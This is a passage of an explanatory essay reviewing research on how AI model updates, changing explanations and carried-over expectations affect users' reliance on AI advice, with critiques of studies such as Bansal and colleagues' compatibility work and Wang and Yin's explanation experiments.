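After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. In one group, the update was compatible with what workers had learned, because Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. In another group, the update was incompatible, and Marvin failed on objects it used to get right. In a third group, Marvin's mistakes followed the old rule but were less frequent. Compared with having no update, workers did better after the compatible update and worse after the incompatible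 one, because the incompatible update made them learn a new rule.

The next table gives the expected earnings in cents per object, assuming that the incompatible update makes no mistakes on blue squares.

| What the worker does | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accepts advice except on blue squares | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
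| Knows Marvin's current rule | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After the incompatible update, a worker who keeps using the old rule earns less than one who never learned any rule. This negative transfer is large partly because the penalty for a mistake is high. If a mistake cost 4 cents instead of 16, the same worker would still earn 2 cents per object.

The new rule was also harder to learn, so some of the damage may come from its extra feature. Both the compatible and incompatible updates used three features instead of two, and Bansal and colleagues found in other tests that workers learned rules with fewer features more easily. After the compatible update, a worker could ignore the third feature and lose only 0.2 cents per object, but after the incompatible one, the worker had to learn all three from scratch.

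### Measuring compatibility

An update is *locally compatible* with a particular user if the new model is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. It is *globally compatible* if the new model is right in every case where the old one was, whoever the user is. Few real updates will meet the second standard, so the researchers also define a score:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

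A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. Bansal and colleagues' formula gives 0 only if the new model fails in every case that the old one got right, although they write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new. If all of the new model's mistakes in the doctor's example are new, both models are right for 93 patients in 100, and the score is 93/95, or 0.98.

Even a high global score can't show whether the mistakes concern the patients for whom the doctor trusts the AI most. If one patient in ten is elderly and all the mistakes concern elderly patients, the AI is now wrong about a fifth of the people for whom she trusts it most. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes fitting updates to individual users. In one set of tests, where the "users" were categories of records rather than people working with an AI, personalizing improved the trade-off between compatibility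 and accuracy by 60.5 percent for the category "Wife" but by only 3.9 percent for "Own-child".

To see how compatible ordinary retraining leaves a new model with the one it replaces, Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. Each old model learned from 200 records and its replacement from 5,000. All six replacements were better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

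By comparison, the incompatible update in the game can't have scored below 0.81, because a model that is right 85 percent of the time makes too few mistakes to score lower. The six replacements therefore broke more of what used to work than the update that hurt the workers. They wouldn't necessarily do more harm in practice, though. A jump from 200 records to 5,000 is much bigger than most updates, and a real model's mistakes rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so users would have had less knowledge of them to lose.

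The score of 0.40 for one of the models that predict deaths is also hard to interpret. If the new model was at least as accurate as the old one, the old one was right in at most 62.5 percent of cases. Most hospital patients survive, so predicting survival for everyone should be right more often than that. Perhaps the researchers balanced the sample, or the new model ranked patients by risk better but made more errors.

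### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing what they train it to minimize. Bansal and colleagues use

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right

With λ set to 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but this encourages it to copy the old mistakes. When they varied λ, they could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains reduced performance more.

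This resembles the penalty in Transferable XAI, but it changes the AI's predictions, not just the explanation of them. *Creating better AI partners*, Microsoft's blog post about the research, presents compatibility and explanation as complementary. When compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, it recommends that developers explain to users how the model has changed.

### New reasons for the same advice

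An update can also change the reasons for a model's advice without changing the advice itself. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested such updates in three experiments on Mechanical Turk. Participants judged 15 cases with one model, read that it was being updated, and judged 15 more. For each case they gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation with the two attributes that had contributed most to it, and then gave a second answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

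Everyone saw the same cases and recommendations, but the explanations after the update differed by group. In the high-similarity group, the explanations included the same two attributes that the old model's would have. In the medium-similarity group, they usually shared one attribute with the old model's explanation, and in the low-similarity group, they usually shared none.

The first experiment was about poisonous mushrooms, a subject most people know little about. In one case, the old model's explanation would have listed a smooth cap and closely spaced gills, while the low-similarity model's explanation listed leafy ground and how the mushrooms grow together.

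The other two experiments were about predicting whether borrowers would default on a loan. In a pilot study, 184 people had rated income, credit score and loan size as the most relevant facts, and the borrower's state and two calendar months as the least relevant. In one experiment, the low-similarity group saw senseless explanations from the old model and sensible ones from the new model. For example, the old model's explanation for predicting repayment would have been that the borrower lived in California and had opened a first credit account in August. The new model's explanation was a good credit score and an income above $100,000. In the other experiment, the order was reversed.

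The table compares the low-similarity group with the high-similarity group. Differences are in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| | Mushrooms | Loans, reasons become sensible | Loans, reasons become senseless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 361 | 394 | 412 |
| Knew all three old patterns | 98 | 112 | 120 |
| Thought the explanations had changed | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.43) | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.69) | No reliable difference |
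| Followed the AI more or less | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Change in stated trust | No reliable difference | 0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
| Change in satisfaction | No reliable difference | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

Wang and Yin conclude that people can perceive changes in explanations, but this is true mainly of those who had learned the old ones. The first 15 cases repeated three patterns, such as "smooth cap and close gills means poisonous", yet fewer than 30 percent of participants could correctly answer a question about each pattern. Among those who could, the low-similarity groups noticed a clear change in both loan experiments (differences of 0.98 and 0.48). The other participants had little understanding of the old explanations for the update to disrupt.

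The evidence on trust is also stronger among participants who had learned the patterns. Their stated trust rose by 0.52 when the explanations became sensible and fell by 0.52 when they became senseless. Neither interval includes zero, whereas both intervals for stated trust in the table just include it.

These shifts may have little to do with the update. People generally trust an AI more when its reasons make sense to them, and someone who had never seen the old model might have rated the new one the same way. Wang and Yin note that one would expect the same pattern with an AI that never changes. To find out whether earlier explanations matter, they would need a group that starts with the new model.

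### Did people really follow the AI just as much?

The study found no reliable difference, but one may still exist. Its main measure was how often participants' final answers matched the AI's, which includes cases where they already agreed with it. The researchers also calculated how often participants switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing. Changes in the two measures had correlations of 0.63 to 0.69, so the main measure partly reflects willingness to follow advice.

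Weak evidence also suggests that behavior can change. Among participants who had learned the loan patterns, those who felt the new explanations fitted their knowledge better tended to follow the AI more. But the researchers didn't randomize who felt this way, so the link might have another cause.

Wang and Yin made the changes in explanation unusually obvious, and suggest that subtler changes in real products are therefore unlikely to affect how often people follow the AI. That seems reasonable for updates that leave the AI's recommendations unchanged, but it doesn't extend to updates that also change them, especially if users find out when a recommendation was wrong.

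Participants who noticed a bigger change in the explanations were also more likely to think that the AI had become more accurate. Its accuracy had risen from 10 correct recommendations out of 15 to 12, but the increase was the same in every group, and participants received no feedback. The researchers suspect that people assume a new version is better and treat a large change as a sign of a large improvement.

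### Why the two studies don't conflict

Bansal and colleagues found that an update that changes where the AI makes mistakes can seriously harm the joint performance of people and the AI. Wang and Yin changed only the reasons the AI gave and found no reliable effect on how people use it.

The studies also measured different things. A worker who follows Marvin as before would show no change in reliance, but would lose money by doing so after an incompatible update. In the mushroom and loan experiments, carrying on as before did no harm because the recommendations were equally good in every group. A finding that people kept following the AI could therefore mean either that they failed to adapt or that they sensibly ignored new wording.

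Neither study shows what happens when the mistakes and the explanations change together, as Wang and Yin say they often do in practice. Users might then realize from a new explanation that their old understanding is out of date. But the new explanation could also wrongly reassure them, if the explanations become more sensible while the AI gets worse at the cases they trust it with.

### The argument about update opacity

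*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same inputs. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and get one diagnosis, then enter identical symptoms for another patient after an update and get a different one. She has to decide which version to believe, and the newer one isn't necessarily right. Identical symptoms can also lead to different diagnoses on the same day if two hospitals update their copies of the system separately.

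The updates in Wang and Yin don't count under this definition, because the output stayed the same. Hatherley also describes update opacity more broadly, as not understanding how an update has changed a system's "reasoning or behaviour", and that would include these updates. The narrower definition seems more useful for safety, since it covers only the cases where the doctor might act differently.

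Hatherley argues that update opacity worsens the drop in performance after an update and slows the recovery. His evidence for the drop is research by Bansal and colleagues. But no group in their game received an explanation of the change, so the results can't show that a lack of understanding prolonged the recovery, and Hatherley's claim remains a plausible prediction.

He also expects that some users will defer to the new version simply because it is new. Wang and Yin's experiments partly support this. People who noticed more change tended to think that the AI had improved, but the groups whose AI changed more didn't reliably follow it more.

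Most explanation methods describe only the current model, so Hatherley concludes that they can't reduce update opacity. He proposes *bi-factual* explanations of why the model now gives one output when it previously gave a different one for a similar case. A list of changed factors, like the one in Transferable XAI, is close to such an explanation.

His main worry is that such explanations are only approximations. For the 50-year-old patient, the AI's scores for diabetes and heart disease differ by 12 points, but the linked explainers' scores differ by less than one point. If these were two versions of the same model, the explanation would miss almost the entire change. For the hour of air pollution in the earlier table, the explainers account for 31 micrograms of the 37-microgram difference between the AI's two outputs. Developers should therefore check how well an explanation captures the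 change in output, because they can't infer this from its fidelity to each version.

Hatherley also sees problems with the other remedies. "Update cards" that list what changed would be hard to maintain for a system that changes every other day, and they would describe the model in general rather than the case at hand. Compatibility scores require agreement on the right answers, which doctors don't have for conditions such as sepsis. He thinks models simple enough to understand directly may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until better solutions exist.

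### Unannounced updates and a missing experiment

All the participants in Wang and Yin's experiments knew that the model had been updated, but users of real products often don't know about updates. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied this with face recognition for historical photographs. Online participants searched for matches to eight photographs, and for each one the system randomly used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model without telling them. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying people in Civil War photographs could switch between the two models themselves, and kept a diary for two weeks.

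Mohanty and colleagues report that people had trouble noticing when the model changed, even though the change affected their behavior and performance. They also report that users formed different theories about how the models worked. The change was harder to notice in the online task because every trial used a new photograph, so participants couldn't compare results for the same face before and after it. Users of real products also rarely see the same case twice.

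A direct test of whether explaining an update helps would give all participants the same incompatible update and randomly assign them to receive no notice, a bare notice, the new model's explanation, or an explanation of what changed. Participants would need feedback on their decisions, and the main result would be how many cases each group needs before its performance recovers. A comparison group should start with the new model.

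The test wouldn't work with Marvin's game, because the workers know nothing about the right answers. A list of changed factors shows how the predictions changed, but not which predictions are now wrong. Doctors sometimes know enough to work that out. If a new version gives much less weight to a patient's age, a doctor who knows that age matters may suspect that its predictions for elderly patients have become less reliable.

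## Whether carried-over understanding leads people to follow wrong AI output

A doctor who expects the heart disease system to work like the diabetes system overrelies on it only if that expectation leads them to accept a wrong heart disease score. The wrong score might look right because it matches what the factors the diabetes system uses would suggest. Or the doctor might have come to trust the diabetes system and so check the heart disease system too little.

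### Judging an AI by one of its answers

People form expectations about an AI even when nobody explains it to them. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this with language models. The researchers asked people recruited online how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task.

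In a pilot survey with random pairs, most people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds and used those more often, so the data show how people generalize but not how often they do. The changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, the best program identified the first 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a baseline given only whether the model's answer was right.

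The program also predicted that people would react more to mistakes than to successes. If a model fails an easy question about colors, people are likely to lower their expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer about colors changes little. That would be a sensible way to judge a human student, but language models can fail in less orderly ways. In the study, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also tracked the players' positions in a puzzle about a soccer team but failed another puzzle with almost the same wording.

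Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how such expectations could do harm. Both models answer every arithmetic question correctly, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who realizes that the first model can only do arithmetic never gets a wrong answer from it. A user who decides that the second is good at math in general will also give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers to all of them. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, the second model is right only two-thirds of the time, but it still gives twice as many correct answers as the first. The user is therefore worse off with the second model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

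Vafa and colleagues then scored eight real models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99 percent confident, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

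That conclusion seems too strong. At the 99 percent setting, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is roughly one minus people's confidence in the model's wrong answers. Their confidence was therefore about 62 percent for GPT-4's mistakes and 61 percent for Alpaca's, a tiny gap, and both figures are far below the 99 percent this cautious user would need before relying on the model. The survey also didn't tell people which model they were judging, and nobody had to act on an answer. The survey is good evidence that people carry expectations from one task to another, but it doesn't show that they follow wrong answers because of those expectations.

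The eight models are several generations old, and people may generalize differently now that they have more experience with chatbots. A more recent experiment, in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), measured which AI suggestions people accepted. In it, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants wrote a cover letter using an assistant that suggests the next sentence. Each participant first watched one of two videos, chosen at random. One explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it works. The researchers deliberately put spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions.

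Rismani and colleagues expected people who knew how the assistant works to catch more of its mistakes. This group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The researchers suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much.

The evidence that carried-over understanding leads people to follow wrong AI output is still weak. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went in the opposite direction: 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the assistant works contained grammatical errors, compared with 22 percent for the others. The video taught nothing about spotting spelling mistakes, so it could have raised people's confidence without making them better at checking. Someone who moves from a diabetes system they understand well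 to a heart disease system could be in a similar position, since familiarity with this kind of AI doesn't help them tell when a heart disease score is wrong.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is largely a strategic choice. People check an AI when the likely benefit is worth the effort. Explanations hadn't reduced overreliance in several earlier experiments, but the researchers point out that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal is hardly easier than guessing the total from a photograph.

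They tested their theory with mazes. Participants had to find the exit with help from a simulated AI.

| Participants | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones |
| 340 and 286 (two studies) | Effort needed to understand the explanation | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more |
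| 114 | Payment for a correct answer | Higher payment reduced overreliance |
| 76 | How much money an explanation was worth to people | Explanations were worth more when they were easier or the maze was harder |

(These numbers add up to 1,156, but the paper gives a total of 731, so the samples probably overlap.)

A simplified version of the theory is that people check an output when

(accuracy with checking − accuracy of the AI) × value of a correct answer > effort of checking

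A person deciding whether to check an AI system's output has to estimate how often the system is wrong, and experience with an earlier system could mislead them. The network in Wang and colleagues gives the right answer for 83 percent of people for diabetes and 74 percent for heart disease. Suppose that a doctor who checks every output carefully would be right 85 percent of the time for either disease. Checking would then improve accuracy by 2 percentage points for diabetes and 11 for heart disease. A doctor who assumes that the heart disease system is as reliable as the diabetes system will see little reason to check it, and will miss mistakes that checking would have caught.

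This could happen to someone who knows every factor of the new system. People can carry over trust separately from their knowledge of the factors, and trust is more directly linked to overreliance. Explaining how the factors change, as Transferable XAI does, wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about accuracy. A simple statement of how often each system is wrong might help more and would be much easier to remember.

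The theory also applies to someone who reuses an old explanation, because using factors already in memory takes less effort than learning new ones. In the think-aloud study by Wang and colleagues, one participant who had no explanation for the second disease multiplied the patient's values by the factors for the first. In a version where the attributes changed, another participant kept the old factors but adjusted them by about 10 percent. Some participants who could see how Transferable XAI relates the two systems still found it complex, and several participants preferred separate explanations because they were simpler.

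Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory predicts that people will check more often and overrely less if an old explanation makes checking almost effortless. This assumes that people can find the mistake by checking. In a maze, a person can trace the suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. But a person who multiplies blood sugar by a factor learns only the explainer's output, which doesn't show whether the patient is ill. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that explanations can't reveal a model's errors to someone with no relevant intuition about the task.

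Checking a score against old factors works even less well. Someone who checks a heart disease score against the diabetes factors will accept a wrong score if it is close to what those factors give, and reject a correct one if it isn't. Reusing an old explanation may therefore change which wrong outputs people accept more than it changes how many they accept. It could also increase the number, if people feel they have already checked the score and don't look at the patient's other test results. The maze experiments can't settle this, because participants always got explanations of the AI they were using.

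Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects how the model reached its output (*faithfulness*), whether people find it understandable (*plausibility*) and whether it helps them do what they want (*utility*). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and may then give people unjustified confidence. An explanation carried over from another system is especially likely to do this, because it makes as much sense to the user as before but was faithful to a different system.

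The explanations in Sun's thesis are highlighted words, written reasons and step-by-step reasoning. They contain no list of factors to memorize, so a user who switches to another language model is more likely to carry over a general trust in that kind of explanation. The thesis also includes *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking study in which users can consult evidence as well as the AI's explanation. Users can compare the claim directly with the evidence, a kind of check the mazes also allowed, instead of asking whether the AI's reasons sound familiar.

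### Comparisons with everyday life

An explanation can also draw on what people knew before they used an AI. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether everyday analogies help people without medical training understand a medical AI. In the paper's example, an AI detects prostate cancer from the arrangement of glands in a tissue sample, and the explanation compares this to recognizing a unicorn by its horn.

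The researchers collected 600 analogies from 100 online workers and asked experts to judge them. Analogies the experts rated higher in quality also tended to seem more helpful. They then gave 280 people a skin cancer detection task with an AI that made mistakes, and compared five conditions with different explanations.

The analogies didn't improve *appropriate reliance*, accepting the AI's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Analogies that people could request may have made it worse. Participants did relatively well when they saw only the part of the explanation about the medical task, without the everyday comparison. This made them less likely to reject correct advice, but also more likely to accept wrong advice. They may have just agreed with the AI more often, which improves results when the AI is usually right, even if people can't spot its mistakes.

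The unicorn example suggests why an analogy might not help people spot wrong AI output. The analogy conveys that the pattern of glands is a very strong sign of cancer. If the AI has misread the image and the pattern isn't there, the comparison is just as vivid and convincing. People would need help judging whether the pattern is present, or whether something else could have caused it. He and colleagues also found that people's intuitions and experience affected how they understood the analogies, so a comparison that works for one person may mean little to another.

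This result is at most weak evidence against Transferable XAI. An analogy with a unicorn gives a rough idea of how much a sign matters, while Transferable XAI gives exact relations between two systems the user has seen. The experiment also had only about 56 people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the result suggests that neither method should be judged by whether people find it helpful. The analogies seemed helpful and were sensibly selected, but they didn't help people decide when to reject the AI's advice.

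### When the model is wrong about the disease

The heart disease score falls as blood sugar rises, which contradicts medical knowledge, so someone can understand this system correctly and still be misled by it. Wang and colleagues say their work assumes the AI's relations match those in the real world, but that assumption looks false for blood sugar.

The reversal probably comes from the AI and not just the explainer. The penalty on changes is larger for reversing a factor than for setting it to zero, so the reversal must have improved the fit enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

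The researchers may have created the reversal themselves when they selected a roughly balanced sample from the health survey, if they balanced it by including extra people with each disease. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people have diabetes, and that heart disease affects 20 percent of them and 8 percent of the rest. Then 200 people have both diseases, 800 have only diabetes and 720 have only heart disease. In a sample of everyone with at least one of the diseases plus 1,000 healthy people, 20 percent of people with diabetes have heart disease, compared with 42 percent of people without diabetes. Diabetes appears to protect the heart because the sample includes everyone who has only heart disease but just 1,000 of the 8,280 healthy people.

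This would also explain why chest pain lowered the diabetes score in the first explanation. It explains less well why having a diabetic relative raised the heart disease score, although fitting the two diseases together may have pulled that factor towards its value for diabetes. Comparing the AI's predictions with a random sample of the population would show whether the theory is right.

The AI's accuracy wouldn't reveal such a problem, because the researchers tested it on people from the same sample. The 74 percent figure could be genuine, and the predictions might only start to fail in an ordinary clinic, where doctors see patients who haven't been selected this way.

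The heart disease explainer gives a score of 26 to the patient from earlier, who is average in everything except a blood sugar of 8.4 percent. If each point of blood sugar raised the score by 3 instead of lowering it, the score would be 38. In a clinic that calls in everyone who scores above 30, the reversed sign could keep this patient from getting an appointment.

If the AI also gives 26 and the patient does have heart disease, the old diabetes factors could lead a user to question the score, as in the earlier example. A user who has correctly learned that the blood sugar factor reverses sees nothing unusual, and so loses this accidental safeguard. Transferable XAI points out the reversal to its users, so it could make this kind of overreliance more common among people who take their medical knowledge from the AI.

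A doctor might benefit from the same explanation. It labels blood sugar "5.1 times smaller" with a red "(Opp)" for opposite, which draws attention to the relation that a doctor should question. A list of heart disease factors would also include the −3, but a reader could more easily overlook it. A loss of trust would be justified here, although Wang and colleagues treat experts' loss of trust as a drawback of misleading explanations. It would be even better if the doctor distrusted only the blood sugar factor and allowed for it in patients with unusual levels. It is not yet known whether doctors can do this under time pressure.

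### At work

None of these studies follows professionals who use several AI systems with explanations in their jobs. Mohanty and colleagues' diary study comes closer to everyday work than most, but it was about how people notice and make sense of a change of model. Professionals have less time to check each output than people in an experiment and more to lose from a mistake, and they may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, lack of time should increase overreliance and higher stakes should reduce it, so it's hard to guess the overall effect from the experiments.

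A hospital group that introduces a heart disease system could run the overreliance test outlined earlier with real patients. It would first train doctors in randomly chosen departments on the diabetes system, and later compare the decisions of doctors in all departments with the patients' diagnoses.

If trust carries over, doctors trained on the diabetes system should accept more wrong heart disease scores of every kind. If they carry over the diabetes factors instead, they should accept more of the wrong scores that fit those factors and fewer of those that don't. Both groups of departments might then make the same number of mistakes, so the hospital would have to look at which patients the doctors misjudged.
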